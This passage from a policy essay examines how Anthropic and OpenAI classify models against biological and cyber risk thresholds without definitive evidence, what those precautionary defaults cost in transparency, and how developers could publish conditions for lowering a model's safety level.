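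The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, agreed. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers because the company acted without definitive evidence of risk. That praise is for one release and doesn't address what should happen when a company makes the same provisional decision for a year or more.

Acting early also saves effort on borderline decisions. Once Anthropic had accepted ASL-3 for its large models, it could aim its trials with human participants at the higher thresholds, as it was doing by November 2025. That was probably a better use of expert biologists' time than another attempt to settle whether a model had crossed CBRN-3.

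Safeguards can also spread to other companies without proof that they are needed. When Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, it wrote that some other developers had adopted classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. It counted this as a success of the policy, although it cannot show how much its example influenced them.

### What the default costs

The most direct objection is that a threshold loses its purpose when nobody tests whether models have crossed it. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wanted its safeguards to be "proportional", with the strictest ones on the models that pose the greatest risk and more flexibility for the rest. It planned to measure its models regularly and adjust the safeguards to the results. Applying one level to every new model, whatever the results, departs from that plan.

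The same weakness could affect the thresholds that still matter for a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi called Anthropic's judgements on its risk categories "a function of vibes". In a trial on CB-2, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, and thezvi asked what higher number would have changed that. thezvi agreed with this decision and thought most of Anthropic's decisions were good, but criticized the method behind them.

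A second drawback is that the public learns less about what the models can do. One reader commenting on Obsolete's article on the Effective Altruism Forum said he was slightly confused about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Anthropic had faced a version of this problem itself, since its own doubts were a weak argument for others to act.

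A model's system card provides information beyond its safety level. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5* contrasts the 150 pages Anthropic published on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro. A specialist can learn a great deal from a card that long, but most readers, including legislators, will see only the level.

Outsiders also have to trust the company about the safeguards. Obsolete's article pointed out that Anthropic itself judges whether it complies with its policy, and that the only penalty for breaking the policy is damage to its reputation. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness. In *ChatGPT Agent*, a critic who runs a website analysing companies' safety claims wrote that a claim to have OpenAI's required security controls is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

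The objection with the most serious consequences is that a developer can take precautions when they cost little and rely on its own judgement when they cost a lot. Suppose a developer applies a safeguard whenever the harm it expects to prevent is greater than the cost. If the ability would lead to 1,000 units of harm without the safeguard, and the safeguard costs 10 units, the developer will apply it when the chance that the model has the ability is above 1%. If the safeguard costs 300 units, the chance must be above 30%. A developer that put the chance at 10% in both cases would apply only the cheaper safeguard, even though it was equally uncertain.

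This is a reasonable way to make decisions, and most people decide on insurance the same way. But it differs from the rule in version 2.2, which required stronger safeguards whenever a rule-out failed, regardless of cost. An outsider also cannot tell from the level alone how worried the developer is, because the level depends partly on what the safeguards cost. Anthropic's different treatment of doubt at CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 fits this pattern, though nothing public shows that cost was the reason.

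Automated AI research is a more recent case. According to thezvi, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, and it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. thezvi objected that Anthropic could not be confident of this given METR's estimate. The estimate was for a different internal model, which thezvi considered reasonably close to Mythos 5.2 in ability, and the central figure of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold. But there is real doubt because the range extends to 3, and under the 2025 rule that doubt would have counted as a crossing. Crossing this threshold could require an outside review or, in some circumstances, a delay, either of which would burden a developer much more than a 1% increase in computing.

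### OpenAI's parallel case

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, a threshold close to Anthropic's CBRN-3. In July 2025, two months after Opus 4 was released, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High. OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition and was taking a precautionary approach.

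| OpenAI model | Date | What OpenAI wrote about biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | It treats the model as High, without "definitive evidence" |
| GPT-5 (the reasoning version) | August 2025 | The same, "similarly to ChatGPT agent" |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May 2026 | It is treating the model as High |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | June 2026 | Its evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" |
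| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July 2026 | It is treating all three as High |

OpenAI does not seem to have reversed the classification of ChatGPT agent or later published a finding that confirmed it. Its wording changed much as Anthropic's did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the admission about evidence almost word for word. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) omits the admission but keeps the word "treating".

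GPT-5.5 Instant beat the median expert on virology questions with images but fell short of the expert baselines on two tests of correcting laboratory procedures. On a fourth test, which covered hands-on knowledge, it exceeded the experts' score of 80% only if OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. These scores look more like grounds for doubt than proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

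For a while, the High classification did separate some OpenAI models from others. GPT-5.5 Instant was the first of OpenAI's quick-answering Instant models to get it, nine months after the reasoning version of GPT-5. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended it to every model in the new family, including Luna, the cheapest. Anthropic's smallest model reached the same point three months later.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) comes closest to a confirmation. It reports that evaluations of the model, which OpenAI trained further for biology research, met the High threshold, although it also uses the older phrase about treating the launch as High. The finding concerns a specialised model's test scores, so it doesn't establish what a novice could do with that model or with ChatGPT agent.

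GPT-Rosalind-5.5 also shows that a level may not correspond to a fixed set of safeguards. Although this model had the firmest biological finding, OpenAI did not use the automatic real-time monitors that block unsafe answers in its widely available models. OpenAI relied mainly on restricting access to approved organisations.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. By 3 September it had settled the question, writing in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold". Anthropic had left the equivalent question about Opus 4 open for more than a year.

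The difference probably comes from how the thresholds are defined. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. A company can show this by watching the model do it. CBRN-3 also depends on the novice using the model, so a company cannot settle it by watching the model work by itself. A threshold for what a model can do alone is easier to confirm, but it may miss dangers that arise only when people and models work together.

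### What a more informative determination would contain

A developer could publish separate statements about ability, doubt and safeguards. The statement on ability would give the evidence for and against the model having crossed the threshold, and the statement on doubt would estimate the probability that it has, such as 20% to 50%. Readers could then see the doubt grow from one release to the next, which they can't see if the developer writes only "not determined". These estimates would be subjective, but so are the judgements that companies already make without numbers.

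The most useful addition to a threshold determination would be a statement of what finding would lower the safety level. For example, in Anthropic's trial of written plans, the uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53, just below the acceptable limit of 2.8, but the groups were too small to show whether the true uplift was below that limit. If the published spread of 13 points is a standard deviation, and larger groups would have had the same averages, Anthropic would have needed about 80 people in each group, roughly as many as the later laboratory trial had, to rule out an uplift of 2.8 or more with one-sided 95% confidence.

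Anthropic could therefore have written in May 2025 that it would return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if a trial of about that size showed uplift clearly below 2.8 and a hands-on trial found no large gain. It could also have set a date for reporting back. Anthropic might never have paid for the trials, but outsiders would have known which evidence was missing and roughly what it would cost to get.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to specify in advance what evidence would show that its ASL-3 safeguards were keeping risk within an accepted range. It did not require the company to specify what evidence would show that a model did not need them. The policy also allowed the Responsible Scaling Officer to limit further training of a model that was "just barely below" a threshold. In its card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI proposed 50% correct answers as the point of concern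 on a test of predicting how proteins bind, and an 80% win rate against an existing design tool on a test of DNA design. It did not write that a score below these marks would lower the model's level.

Publishing such conditions has drawbacks. A company could design a trial to meet the letter of its own condition, though having independent researchers run the trial could reduce this risk. A detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers, so the company could publish the size of the effect it is looking for while keeping the tasks secret. A condition might also go out of date as models and attackers' methods improve, so it would need to expire, perhaps when the next stronger model is released.
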